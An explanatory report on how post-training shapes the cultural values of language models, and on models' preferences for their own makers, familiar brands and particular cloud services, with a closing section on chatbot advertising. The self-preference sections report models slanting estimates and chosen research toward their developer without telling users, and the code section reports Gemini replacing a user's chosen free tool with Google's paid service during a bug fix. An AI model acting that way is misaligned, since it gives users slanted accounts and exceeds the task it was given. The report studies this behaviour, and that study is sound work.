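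The evidence for this transfer is better for skills than for facts or norms. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) tested small models before and after post-training on almost entirely English examples. Reading comprehension improved in most of the nine languages tested and did not significantly worsen in any. Transfer was less reliable on a task that required copying the answer out of a passage. On that task, a model whose example answers were 99.9 percent English got worse in six of the nine languages, while a model whose examples were 13 percent non-English improved in six.

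Durmus and colleagues found that a model's answers in Russian were closer to American than to Russian opinion, which fits this explanation. But text in languages other than English also contains Western material. Naous and colleagues found that even models trained only on Arabic often preferred Western names and dishes.

Changing the language of a prompt changes the answers, but not necessarily toward local values. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that what models treat as politically neutral depends on the language of the prompt. These differences, measured across 16 languages, had no detectable relation to speakers' answers in the World Values Survey. With so few languages, the test could have missed a weak or moderate relation.

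### Example answers

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers to a large set of prompts. Contractors or employees write some of these answers, and other models generate many of the rest.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked how training examples change a model's opinions. The researchers trained separate copies of four base models, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, on two public datasets, WildChat and Alpaca. WildChat contains real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains tasks and answers that an OpenAI model generated. At intervals during training, the researchers asked each model 550 questions across 11 topics (for example, whether a country should stop immigration). GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed,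 and its labels matched the researchers' own on 92 percent of a sample.

Training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, and the share neared its peak within the first 9 percent of training steps. Training on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15. The training examples leaned the same way, with 72 percent of the relevant answers in WildChat neutral and 67 percent of those in Alpaca supportive. Both datasets are meant to teach models to follow instructions, and the shift in the models' answers on immigration was a side effect.

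The same base models ended up with different opinions after training on different examples, which is evidence that the examples caused the difference. But the experiment did not measure how close the models' opinions were to those of any country, and supporting immigration is not a specifically Western position. The experiment shows one way that Western example answers could produce a Western lean, but not how much of the existing lean arose that way.

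Training on example answers can also make a model serve some English speakers better than others. Ryan and colleagues had models guess a secret word from transcripts of a game in which one player gives another clues to it. Before post-training, the models did about equally badly with American, Indian and Nigerian players. After SFT, one model based on Mistral 7B had improved by 29 points on American conversations, 20 on Nigerian ones and 15 on Indian ones. Later training on ratings made much less difference.

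### Who rates the answers, and what a reward model learns

In the next stage, people or models compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers often use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the reward model's estimate of the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

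Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of one point gives 0.73. Training adjusts the scores to fit the raters' choices. The reward model can then score answers to questions no rater saw, including in languages no rater speaks. If the raters were mostly Americans who liked direct emails, it might give high scores to them in Korean as well.

The assistant then learns to give answers with higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

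p(answer) · e^(β · r(answer))

Here p is the answer's probability before this stage and β sets how much the reward counts. Suppose a model asked about a problem at work says "tell your boss directly" 80 percent of the time and "ask a senior colleague to raise it" 20 percent of the time. Raters prefer the second answer 73 percent of the time, so its reward is one point higher. With β = 1, that point multiplies the second answer's relative weight by 2.72, from 0.2 to 0.54, while the first answer's stays at 0.8. The model still gives the direct advice about 60 percent of the time. A lean from earlier training can therefore persist even if the raters do not share it.

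Little information is available about the raters. OpenAI reported that InstructGPT's raters were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. InstructGPT was a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, and Ryan and colleagues note that most datasets of human preferences since then lack these details. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), raters have often been crowdworkers, technology workers and students from WEIRD populations. They are therefore a plausible source of the lean, but confirming this would require training the same model on ratings from different countries and comparing the results.

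In many public datasets, a model supplies the ratings. GPT-4 did so for three of the four assistants that Ryan and colleagues examined most closely. One of these datasets was used to train the reward model for Starling, a small open assistant. Ryan and colleagues collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model score 181 countries as answers. For the countries that also appeared in Gallup polls, its ranking closely matched Americans' opinions (a rank correlation of 0.93 with the 2017 poll and 0.85 with the 2023 poll). The match was not perfect, since Morocco was among the highest-ranked countries in the full list, along with the United States.

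Starling did not learn this ranking. Its preferences among countries had little in common with the reward model's and closely resembled those of other assistants built on Mistral 7B. Ryan and colleagues suggest that questions about countries were too rare in this stage of training for the scores to matter.

### Why ratings often leave values where they were

Bhatia and colleagues also trained their models on two standard sets of rated answers. The models' opinions changed less than they had during SFT, and the researchers call the changes minimal. That slightly understates them, because on climate change the supportive share rose by 20 points with one training method and 27 with another. But in most of the rated pairs, the preferred and rejected answers took the same position and differed in style or length, so the models could learn little about which opinions to prefer.

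To test this explanation, the researchers generated pairs of answers with opposite opinions for 9,453 prompts. They first used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant on the pairs without a separate reward model. Favoring the supportive answers raised support for immigration by 53 points, while favoring the opposing answers moved the model only part of the way toward opposition. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses a reward model, barely changed the model's position in either direction, probably because it penalizes moving away from the earlier model.

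Reward models also bring values of their own, because developers usually build them from existing language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models. For prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", they calculated the score each model gave to every token in its vocabulary as an answer. Reward models built from Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about personal achievement and freedom, and those built from Google's Gemma to words about love and friendship. The base versions of Llama and Gemma differed in the same way, so the difference began in pretraining.

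The researchers then trained reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma on identical data with identical settings. The difference between them shrank during about the first third of training, then stopped shrinking. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 rated pairs or more, and even then reward models built from Qwen stayed different from the other two. The experiment used one-word answers and did not compare any model with a human population, and Llama and Gemma are both American. It still shows that the same ratings can produce different values in different models, so hiring raters from more countries might not be enough to remove a lean.

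Pretraining may also determine which languages a reward model scores most consistently. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), a reward model built from Qwen was most consistent on questions about culture when the prompts were in Chinese, while two built from Llama and Gemma were most consistent in English. The study suggests that the mix of languages in pretraining explains the difference, but it did not test this by varying the mix.

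### Models before and after tuning

Comparing a base model with its tuned version measures the combined effect of examples and ratings. Ryan and colleagues did this with nine models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, using 245 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that people in seven countries had answered. Before tuning, Llama 2's answers were 0.3 percentage points closer to American opinion than to Jordanian opinion, and afterward they were 4.5 points closer. Its lean toward American over Chinese opinion grew from 1.4 to 3.1 points. Its answers were 2.5 points closer to Nigerian than to American opinion before tuning, but 3.5 points closer to American opinion afterward. Its similarity to American opinion relative to German or Australian opinion did not change significantly.

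The other models changed in similar ways. Tuning also increased the US bias of every model family that Mor-Lan and colleagues tested. But base models are poor at multiple-choice questions, so their near-equal similarity to several countries may reflect unreliable answers rather than balanced values. Ryan and colleagues used models that other developers had already trained, so they could not tell which examples or ratings caused the change.

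Tuning pushes some models toward individualism and others toward local custom. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, gave models situations in which a local custom conflicts with a personal preference. In one, a guest at a family dinner in Ukraine can finish the meal and compliment the host, as is customary, or leave some food to show that they are full. The tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B chose the personal preference much more often than its base version, and Qwen 3 4B somewhat more often. The tuned versions of Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B moved toward the custom, Mistral most of all. Qwen and DeepSeek are both Chinese but moved in opposite directions, so the direction does not follow the developer's nationality.

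Choosing personal preference over local custom is also not the same as being Western. In another of the situations, the local custom is itself Western, since it is to enter a Finnish sauna without a swimsuit. Borah and colleagues also gave some of the situations to 200 people from Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, and Llama followed the custom more often than they did, even after tuning. These mixed results do not contradict the lean toward American survey answers in Ryan and colleagues' study, because a model may become more American in its opinions about politics or religion without becoming more willing to break a host's customs.

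### Written principles

Anthropic, which develops Claude, uses a method called Constitutional AI, in which the developer makes some of a model's values explicit by writing a list of principles, or constitution. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model first learns from answers revised to fit the principles. In a second stage, a model compares answers using the principles, and these comparisons replace human ratings. Anyone can read and criticize the constitution, whereas the values in a set of ratings remain unstated.

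Anthropic's 2023 constitution took principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service, DeepMind's rules for its chatbot Sparrow, and Anthropic's own research. One of several principles about culture instructed the model to choose the answer "least likely to be viewed as harmful or offensive to a non-western audience". *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* objects that such a sentence is a poor substitute for the views of people outside the West.

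The January 2026 version replaced the list with a long document that explains the reasons for its instructions and relies more on the model's judgment. It asks Claude to act in ways that people from many traditions would have reason to welcome, and to avoid reducing the world's diversity. Anthropic's staff still wrote it, so it is still an open question whose values it contains.

*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) argues that a constitution written within the culture that already dominates the training text codifies that culture's values instead of correcting for them. Pourdavood, an independent researcher, took 55 questions from the World Values Survey on which countries differ widely, asked Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) each one five times, and compared its answers with national averages from up to 90 countries. Claude's answers correlated most strongly with those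 of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84), and least with those of Libya (0.28). The United States ranked 14th (0.77), so "American" is not the best description of Claude's answers.

On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude was outside the range of all the national averages.

| Question | Claude | Range of national averages |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality is justifiable (1 to 10) | 10 | 1.12 to 9.02 |
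| Sex before marriage is justifiable (1 to 10) | 10 | 1.12 to 8.83 |
| The death penalty is justifiable (1 to 10) | 1 | 1.67 to 7.18 |
| Men make better political leaders (1, agree strongly, to 4, disagree strongly) | 4 | 1.73 to 3.69 |

*A selection of answers, from Pourdavood.*

These positions are less unusual than Pourdavood suggests by calling them beyond those of any human population. The comparison is with national averages, and an average can reach 10 only if everyone in the country answers 10. In a country with an average of 9.02, many people probably answered 10, as Claude did. Claude is unusual in giving such answers almost every time, while every country has people who disagree.

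The study also turned each question into a request for advice, for example from a parent whose son has just come out as gay. A separate copy of the same model then judged what position the advice implied. Adding "I'm writing to you from" and the name of one of 12 countries hardly changed that position. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, and about three quarters of the comparisons showed no change. When the position did change, it moved toward the country's own survey answers 60 percent of the time. A human coder agreed closely with Claude's coding on 40 replies. However, one short sentence about location is a weak test of whether a model can adapt.

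The results do not establish that the constitution caused the profile. Pourdavood had no version of Claude trained without a constitution for comparison, and acknowledges that pretraining or human ratings may have contributed. In the study by Tao and colleagues, GPT-4o gave answers close to Finland's, although OpenAI did not train it on Anthropic's constitution. Nguyen and Ahmad used different questions and prompts and placed the later Claude Sonnet 4.6 well below GPT-4o on self-expression values, so the extreme position may not hold for newer models or other tests. Both models Pourdavood tested, Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 4.5, date from before the 2026 constitution.

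It is also debatable whether the sources of the constitution are Western. The drafters of the Universal Declaration included Peng-chun Chang of China and Charles Malik of Lebanon. But a model that applies a principle such as "choose the response that is least discriminatory" to a survey will tend to choose the end of the scale, whoever wrote the principle, because the principle maximizes one value and leaves out competing ones.

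### Learning from other models' answers

Developers often train models on answers from an existing model because these are cheaper than answers from human writers. Several of the assistants that Ryan and colleagues tested were trained partly on ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users posted online. If ChatGPT's answers lean toward American views, a model trained to reproduce them may lean the same way, even if its developer never chose that.

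This could help explain why Haslett and colleagues found Chinese models almost as close to American survey answers as American models were. In *Value Drifts*, training on answers from OpenAI's models changed the opinions of the Chinese Qwen base models, as it did for Llama. Ratings from an American model could have a similar effect, though probably a weaker one if the rated answers differ mainly in style.

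That experiment does not show how companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek trained the assistants they released. Those assistants may resemble American ones because they were trained on American models' answers, because both learned from shared web text, or because developers in both countries reward similar behavior. To separate these explanations, researchers could tune two copies of one Chinese base model, one on answers from an American model and the other on answers by Chinese writers, and compare each copy's answers with those of survey participants from the two countries.

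## Preference for the model's own maker and for established brands

Some companies pay to appear in an assistant's answers, and an operator can instruct a model to sell its products, but models also favor some companies without payment or instruction. Researchers have found that models favor their own developers and well-known brands. Both biases are hard to measure because the favored product may also be the better one.

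### Changing only the company's name

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked six models how likely the AI bubble is to pop in the next five years in *Value Leakage*, a study published in July. In each prompt, the user first mentioned a possible investment in Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek or xAI. The prompts came in three wordings, and within each wording only the company's name changed. Each model answered every prompt 1,000 times.

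The investment looks better if the bubble is unlikely to pop, so a lower probability estimate favors the company the user named. When that company was Anthropic, the estimate fell by 6.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7, about 3 for Opus 4.8 and about 2 for Opus 4.6. The two GPT models showed no consistent preference for OpenAI. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against its maker, giving an estimate 1.2 points higher for Google than for the other companies.

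In a second test, the user shared a tweet in which Gary Marcus, a critic of LLMs, argued that they will not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The user then asked how likely any company was to reach AGI with LLMs by 2035. Some versions of the tweet tagged a company at the end. A high probability counts in favor of the technology that the tagged company sells, and against Marcus's criticism.

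| Model | Bubble, plain | Bubble, formal | Bubble, casual | Tweet, plain | Tweet, formal | Tweet, casual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −3.4 | −1.1 | −4.9 | +2.6 | +1.3 | +4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −5.0 | −8.1 | −6.5 | +2.2 | +1.4 | +6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.1 | −3.5 | −3.7 | +2.4 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | +1.0 | 0.0 | −0.7 | −1.2 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.6 | −0.7 | −0.1 | +0.3 | −0.1 | −1.0 |
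| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +1.7 | +1.3 | +0.5 | −2.5 | +0.4 | −9.7 |

*Change in the estimated probability, in percentage points, when the prompt names the model's own company instead of another, from Betley and colleagues. Negative numbers favor the company in the bubble question, and positive numbers favor it in the tweet question.*

The two newer Claude models favored Anthropic in every wording of both questions. Gemini's lean against Google on the tweet comes mostly from one wording. Most of these shifts are too small for a user to notice, and Betley and colleagues call the bias toward a model's own company small.

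### Career advice and grading

In the third test, the user has an interesting job at one company and an offer from another for duller work with more pay and a team to lead. Instead of an estimate, the user asks only for relevant research papers, each with a two-sentence summary. A language model then scored every summary from 0 (supports staying) to 100 (supports leaving). All the Claude models made the research sound more favorable to leaving when the offer came from Anthropic than when the user already worked there. GPT models showed no such difference, and Gemini again slightly disfavored Google.

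With Claude Fable 5, part of the effect came from the choice of papers. One 2001 paper describes how employees reshape their own work, which suggests that a dull job can become more interesting. Claude cited it in 50 percent of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15 percent when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper also leaned further toward leaving when the offer came from Anthropic (an average score of 60, compared with 53). The selection of papers could be slanted even if a user checked the citations and found every summary accurate.

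The fourth test used coding agents, models that can open files and run programs. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, had to pick the best of four answers to each question in a file. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written all the answers, but the file attributed them at random to Claude Opus 3, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. A fair grader would therefore pick each name 25 percent of the time.

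Both agents favored the names of the two more capable models, Claude Opus 3 and GPT-4o. Between those two, Claude Code preferred its own company's model, by 37 to 26 percent on mathematical proofs. Codex preferred GPT-4o on everyday questions but picked the two equally often on the proofs. This was the only one of the four tests in which a GPT model favored OpenAI. Both preferences disappeared when the researchers told the agents to load only the questions and answers.

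The agents do not seem to favor their own company's model because they think it is better. On everyday questions, Claude Opus 4.7 picked Claude Opus 3 more often than GPT-4o but gave it a lower rating when asked to rate both. GPT-5.4 did the reverse, picking GPT-4o more often but rating it lower. A third agent, built on the Chinese model Qwen, also favored the Anthropic names, so a preference for them does not require a connection to Anthropic.

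### Is it loyalty to the maker?

The bubble question has a similar problem. If every model considered Anthropic a relatively safe investment, Claude would appear to favor its maker and Gemini to disfavor Google. A reader raised this objection in a comment on Betley, Treutlein and colleagues' *Value leakage* (2026), a forum post about the study. The reader reanalyzed the data and found that Gemini, too, gave its lowest probability when the user mentioned Anthropic. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in Claude Opus 4.8's answers also varied about fivefold among the three wordings, so it is hard to predict the result of a fourth.

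The researchers agreed that 20 wordings would have tested this variation better. They also replied that the reader's explanation fits the tweet and the job offer less well. This is convincing for the tweet, because the question is about AGI from any company, so a good opinion of Anthropic is no reason to change the answer. The job offer is less clear, because GPT and Gemini might also make a move to Anthropic sound attractive. That would still be a bias, since the user asked only for research, but it would not be a preference for the model's own maker.

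Betley and colleagues warn against using their results to rank models. They developed most of the tests by trying them on Claude first, and chose them partly because Claude showed a bias. A model may also do well because it has no preference to reveal. In one test, models estimated how many spots all living giraffes have, with a donation to a good or bad cause depending on the estimate. Here too, GPT models shifted their estimates less than Claude models, which could mean that they separate values from facts better or only that they have weaker preferences about the donation.

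One possible cause is the written principles that developers use in training. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic describes its mission and calls Claude central to its commercial success, but also writes that Claude should not privilege the company's interests when helping people. OpenAI's Model Spec rules out revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. Betley and colleagues point out that this difference fits their results. Confirming that the principles are the cause would require training the same model with and without the passages about the company.

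### What users are told

A bias does less harm if the model discloses it. The researchers examined the models' answers and, except in the grading test, the reasoning written before them. For commercial models, mostly only a summary of that reasoning was available. On the bubble question, Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest but almost never acknowledged that it had affected their estimate. On the tweet, they mostly mentioned no conflict. Most models mentioned a possible bias in under 1 percent of their replies about the job offer. Claude Fable 5 did so in 55 percent of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic and 6 percent when the user already worked there. In 1,500 runs, the coding agents never told the user that the names might have influenced them.

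Nobody can tell from a single estimate whether it is biased, so Betley and colleagues calculated how many must have been:

b = (f_own − f_other) / (1 − f_other)

For the bubble question, an answer counts as favorable if it is below the median answer for the other companies. f_own is the share of favorable answers when the user names the model's maker, and f_other is the share when the user names another company. If these are 70 and 50 percent, then b is 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4, so about 40 percent of the answers about the model's maker were biased. If 25 percent of all answers about the maker were favorable and mentioned a conflict of interest, they can account for at most 25 of those 40 points, so at least 15 percent of the answers were biased without any warning.

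### A preference that follows the name

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, used a simpler test to show how easily such a preference can appear. They gave a model a list of good words, such as "love", and bad words, such as "war", and asked it to write one of two model names after each. A model with no preference would match its own name with good words and its rival's with bad ones about half the time.

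| How the researchers reached GPT-4o | GPT over Claude | GPT over Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Public website | 90 | 98 |
| Programming interface, identity not stated | 51 | 53 |
| Programming interface, "you are ChatGPT" | 91 | 94 |
| Programming interface, "you are" the rival | 0.4 | 0.2 |

*Percentage of words that GPT-4o paired in GPT's favor, from Lehr and colleagues.*

When software accessed GPT-4o through its programming interface, the model often could not identify itself. One line in the system prompt was enough to create the preference or reverse it. Models from Google, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral also favored the identity that the researchers gave them, and the effect appeared even with an invented model called Kingo. It also extended to the companies and chief executives associated with those identities.

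Pairing words is very different from giving advice, but Lehr and colleagues also found an effect when models evaluated job candidates and AI technologies. If the preference carries over to ordinary use, an assistant that a bank names after itself might favor the bank, whichever company trained the model.

A model can also favor its own work without seeing any name. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that models consistently preferred résumés they had written to those written by people, but results were much more mixed when the competing résumé came from another model. This looks more like a preference for a certain style than for a company. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models favor the AI industry as a whole, repeatedly ranking AI first when users ask what to study or invest in.

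### Which AI model does an AI model recommend?

Someone choosing an AI assistant may ask one for advice. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rank competing products for uses such as coding and mathematics. A company's product might deserve first place, so they compared each ranking with the products' performance on benchmarks (standard tests). They measured self-promotion by how much higher a model ranked its own company's products than their benchmark performance would place them.

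On average, models ranked their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than the benchmarks did. For example, if the benchmarks put a product third, its maker's model might put it third in four lists and second in a fifth, for an average of 2.8. Benchmarks leave out price and ease of use, which could justify a different ranking, but it would be a coincidence if such factors favored the model's own maker at all three developers.

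OpenAI's models promoted themselves most, although the GPT models that Betley and colleagues tested mostly showed no preference for OpenAI. Betley and colleagues used prompts that mentioned a company in passing, while in the other study, models were asked to rank products. A model might show no bias in response to passing mentions and still exaggerate its own quality when asked about it.

### Known brands against unknown ones

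Most recommendations concern products that the model's developer does not sell. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash a choice of ten skincare products with the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients. One had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names. The models chose the real brand in all 670 trials, ten times as often as expected by chance.

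The researchers then gave the invented brand an advantage.

| Type of advantage | No advantage | Smallest tested | Largest tested | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher rating | 6.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 | 0.075 stars |
| Lower price | 3.6 | 66.8 | 81.5 | 7.3 percent |
| More reviews | 4.2 | 79.7 | 89.0 | 1.6 times as many |

*Percentage of choices that the invented brand won, from Chu and Hou.*

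The break-even point is the advantage at which each brand would win half the time. Chu and Hou estimated it by drawing a straight line between test results. With a rating advantage of a tenth of a star, the invented brand's share rose from 6.0 to 64.3 percent. The line reaches 50 percent about three quarters of the way along, since (50 − 6.0) / (64.3 − 6.0) is about 0.75, so the break-even point is about 0.075 stars.

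The models behind this average differed widely. When the invented brand had the smallest rating advantage, GPT-4o-mini chose it 92 percent of the time and Gemini 83 percent, but Claude only 22 percent. Larger rating advantages raised Claude's figure to no more than about 43 percent, so Claude had no break-even rating in the range tested. The advantage of a real brand nearly vanished when the products differed clearly in overall quality, with the three models choosing a real brand with worse specifications only about 3 percent of the time.

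Brand explained 1.2 percent of the variation in rankings, compared with 82.4 percent for price, rating and reviews. These shares depend on the products in the experiment, which ranged from clearly good to clearly bad. Among products of medium quality, the real brand's average rank was 1.5 and the invented brands' was 5.6. Many products that people compare online have similar ratings, so brand could matter more in practice than it did across the whole experiment.

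Models also reacted to unfounded claims of quality. When the description of an invented brand cited made-up clinical evidence, that brand beat the real one in 73 percent of trials, although the specifications were identical. Warnings of limited stock worked only 12 percent of the time. When all nine invented brands used the same kind of claim, it no longer distinguished them, and the real brand won 94 percent of the time.

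### Famous brands that models leave out

Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, tested whether six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, name the most famous brands most often. They asked each model 40 times per product for up to five brands of cordless drill, hiking jacket, coffee maker, cat food or boat cruise, with web search turned off.

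The models never recommended Black+Decker or Craftsman drills, Braun or Philips coffee makers, or L.L.Bean jackets. Every list of drills consisted of the same five brands, DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi. Disney's cruises almost never appeared, while Viking's did well despite a lower score for salience, a market-research measure of how readily a brand comes to mind. For drills and jackets, the models tended to favor premium brands over mass-market ones.

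These results are consistent with *Incumbent Advantage*, because Chu and Hou compared a real brand with made-up names, while Malthouse and colleagues compared real brands with one another. Their data cover about 16 brands per product, but each list had at most five places, so some well-known brands had to be left out. Fame may help a brand beat an unknown competitor without determining its position among other famous brands.

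To find out what predicts a brand's recommendations, the researchers scored each brand by its place on the lists (1 for first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and 0 for absent) and averaged the scores. The strongest predictor was how often people search for the brand on Google, followed by how much they discuss it online. Advertising spending added almost no predictive power beyond these two. Searches may reflect the same public interest that shapes the training text, so the result does not show that searches cause recommendations.

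A model may have information about a brand that it leaves out of its answers. The researchers wrote 20 shopper requests for each product, including one from a teacher who wants a tough, affordable jacket for school trips. They then tried prompts that used phrases from a brand's own marketing.

| Prompt | Craftsman drills | L.L.Bean jackets |
|---|---|---|
| Product type only | 0 | 0 |
| A shopper's needs | 35.4 | 5.4 |
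| Phrases from the brand's marketing | 81.3 | 88.5 |

*Percentage of lists that included the brand, from Malthouse and colleagues.*

The gap between the last two rows resembles the gap between the facts models can give about a country and the assumptions in their answers. L.L.Bean sells practical jackets for everyday use, but models would seldom recommend it to a shopper who described that need.

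### Whose services end up in code

When a model writes software, its choice of service provider can commit a company to years of payments. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) studied which companies' services appear in code from seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V2.5. The tasks covered 30 kinds of work, such as sending email and recognizing speech, and the prompts did not name a provider.

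The study measures concentration with the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income:

G = Σ (2i − n − 1) · xᵢ / (n · Σ xᵢ)

Here n is the number of providers and xᵢ is how often the model used provider i, counting from the least used to the most used. Suppose a model writes 100 programs and uses four providers 5, 10, 15 and 70 times. The multipliers 2i − n − 1 are −3, −1, 1 and 3, so the top of the fraction is −15 − 10 + 15 + 210 = 200. The bottom is 4 × 100 = 400, and the index is 0.5. It would be 0 if the model used each provider 25 times and 0.75 if it used only one of the four. With more providers, the highest possible value is closer to 1.

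The median index across models and tasks was 0.80. With ten providers, a model would score 0.81 if it used one of them 91 times and the others once each. For speech recognition, DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's service in 98.6 percent of its programs, and all seven models averaged over 78 percent.

Google was each model's most frequent first choice, leading in 27 to 43 percent of the tasks. This is partly because Google offers services for 28 of the 30 tasks, while Amazon covers 20 and Microsoft 18. On the 15 tasks that all three cover, most models favored Amazon. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash favored Google on 8 of the 15, but Meta's Llama also favored Google more often than Amazon, so the maker's interest can't be the whole explanation.

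Models also replaced services that users had already chosen. One of the researchers asked Gemini to fix a bug in a program that used Dragonfly, a speech tool that is free to use, and Gemini rewrote the program to use Google's paid service. Across five kinds of editing task, models made such replacements in 2 percent of responses. Google was the most common new provider but accounted for only 15 percent of the replacements, and models removed Microsoft's services most often. In a small study, 87 percent of participants did not notice the change.

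These models are at least two generations old, and newer coding agents can read documentation and compare prices before writing code. The prompts for new programs also asked for "open-source services", which may have affected the choice of provider.

### When popularity is evidence of quality

A preference for a popular product is not always a bias. Products that work badly tend to lose customers, so when a shopper knows nothing else, a familiar name is some evidence of quality. A widely used programming service also has more published examples, which may help a model write working code for it.

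This makes the result with ten identical products hard to interpret. A model would choose CeraVe every time whether it rated the brand slightly more likely to be good or certain to be good. The break-even points are more informative because they show how much real quality a buyer gives up for the name. For GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, that was less than a tenth of a star, which seems a reasonable amount to give up for a track record. Claude's choices are harder to defend, since it usually chose the real brand even when the other had a clearly higher rating.

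Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, describe a way to separate bias from judgment. They build a set of options in which one is better by a small, known amount. For example, one product meets all of a shopper's requirements and the others each miss one. The gap is small because any capable model would choose the best product if the gap were large, even if the model were biased, and no choice would be wrong if there were no gap. The researchers then add irrelevant information to a worse option, such as a false claim that it comes from a prestigious brand. Several leading models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o, often switched to the worse option even though they could identify the better one without the addition.

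Popularity cannot justify every preference in the code study either. Amazon had 32 percent of the cloud market and appeared in over 30 percent of the programs for cloud hosting, while Microsoft's Azure had 23 percent of the market but appeared in only 2 percent. Customers' choices don't explain a gap this large, though Azure might be harder to use in short programs. When a user has already chosen a service, another service's popularity is no reason to switch without asking.

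Popularity may also become weaker evidence of quality as more people shop with AI assistants. If a model recommends the same five drills to everyone, those drills will sell more and get more reviews and online discussion, whether or not they are the best. The next model will then learn from that text.

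## Advertising, user approval and the pull of revenue

A model can favor a brand such as CeraVe, or the company that made it, without anyone paying for it. Revenue can also shape answers, through advertising and through training. A company can add advertising after training, either as a separate box near the answer or as an instruction in the system prompt to favor certain sellers. Developers also earn more when people like an assistant and return to it, which gives them a reason to train models on what users approve of, even though users sometimes approve of answers that do not serve their interests.

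### Where chatbots carry ads

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. By August 11, it had launched them in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI Brings ChatGPT Ads to 31 European Countries* (2026) reports the next expansion, which included Germany, France and Spain. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to Southeast Asia and Taiwan* lists seven Asian markets added in September. OpenAI added another 26 countries in October, 14 of them in Latin America, according to The News International's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to more countries* (2026).

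OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that ChatGPT Ads has reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83 countries, but adding the 26 new countries to its September figure of 63 makes 89. Ads were already earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

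Google shows ads in AI Mode, the part of its search engine that answers in conversation. In October it extended them from the United States to Australia, Canada, India, Kenya, Malaysia, New Zealand, Nigeria, Pakistan, the Philippines and Singapore. Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom were due by the end of the year, as Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries*. Google is also preparing ads for the Gemini app, as Dergarabedian (2026) describes in *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats*. Horne (2026), in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*, found a vacancy for an engineering director to build the system. Google has a financial motive, since it named lower revenue from AI Mode as one reason for slower growth in search revenue, according to Southern (2026) in *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed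 On Search Growth*. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of ads.

Both companies with ads promise to keep them separate from answers. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) notes that Google promises clear labels. OpenAI goes further, stating in *Ads in ChatGPT* that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter its responses. Users of the Free and Go plans may see a labeled ad below an answer, but not near conversations about health or politics. By default, ChatGPT cannot see the ad. In February, OpenAI wrote that it would show the most relevant ad first. It now also considers how much advertisers bid when choosing which ad to show, but this does not affect what the model writes.

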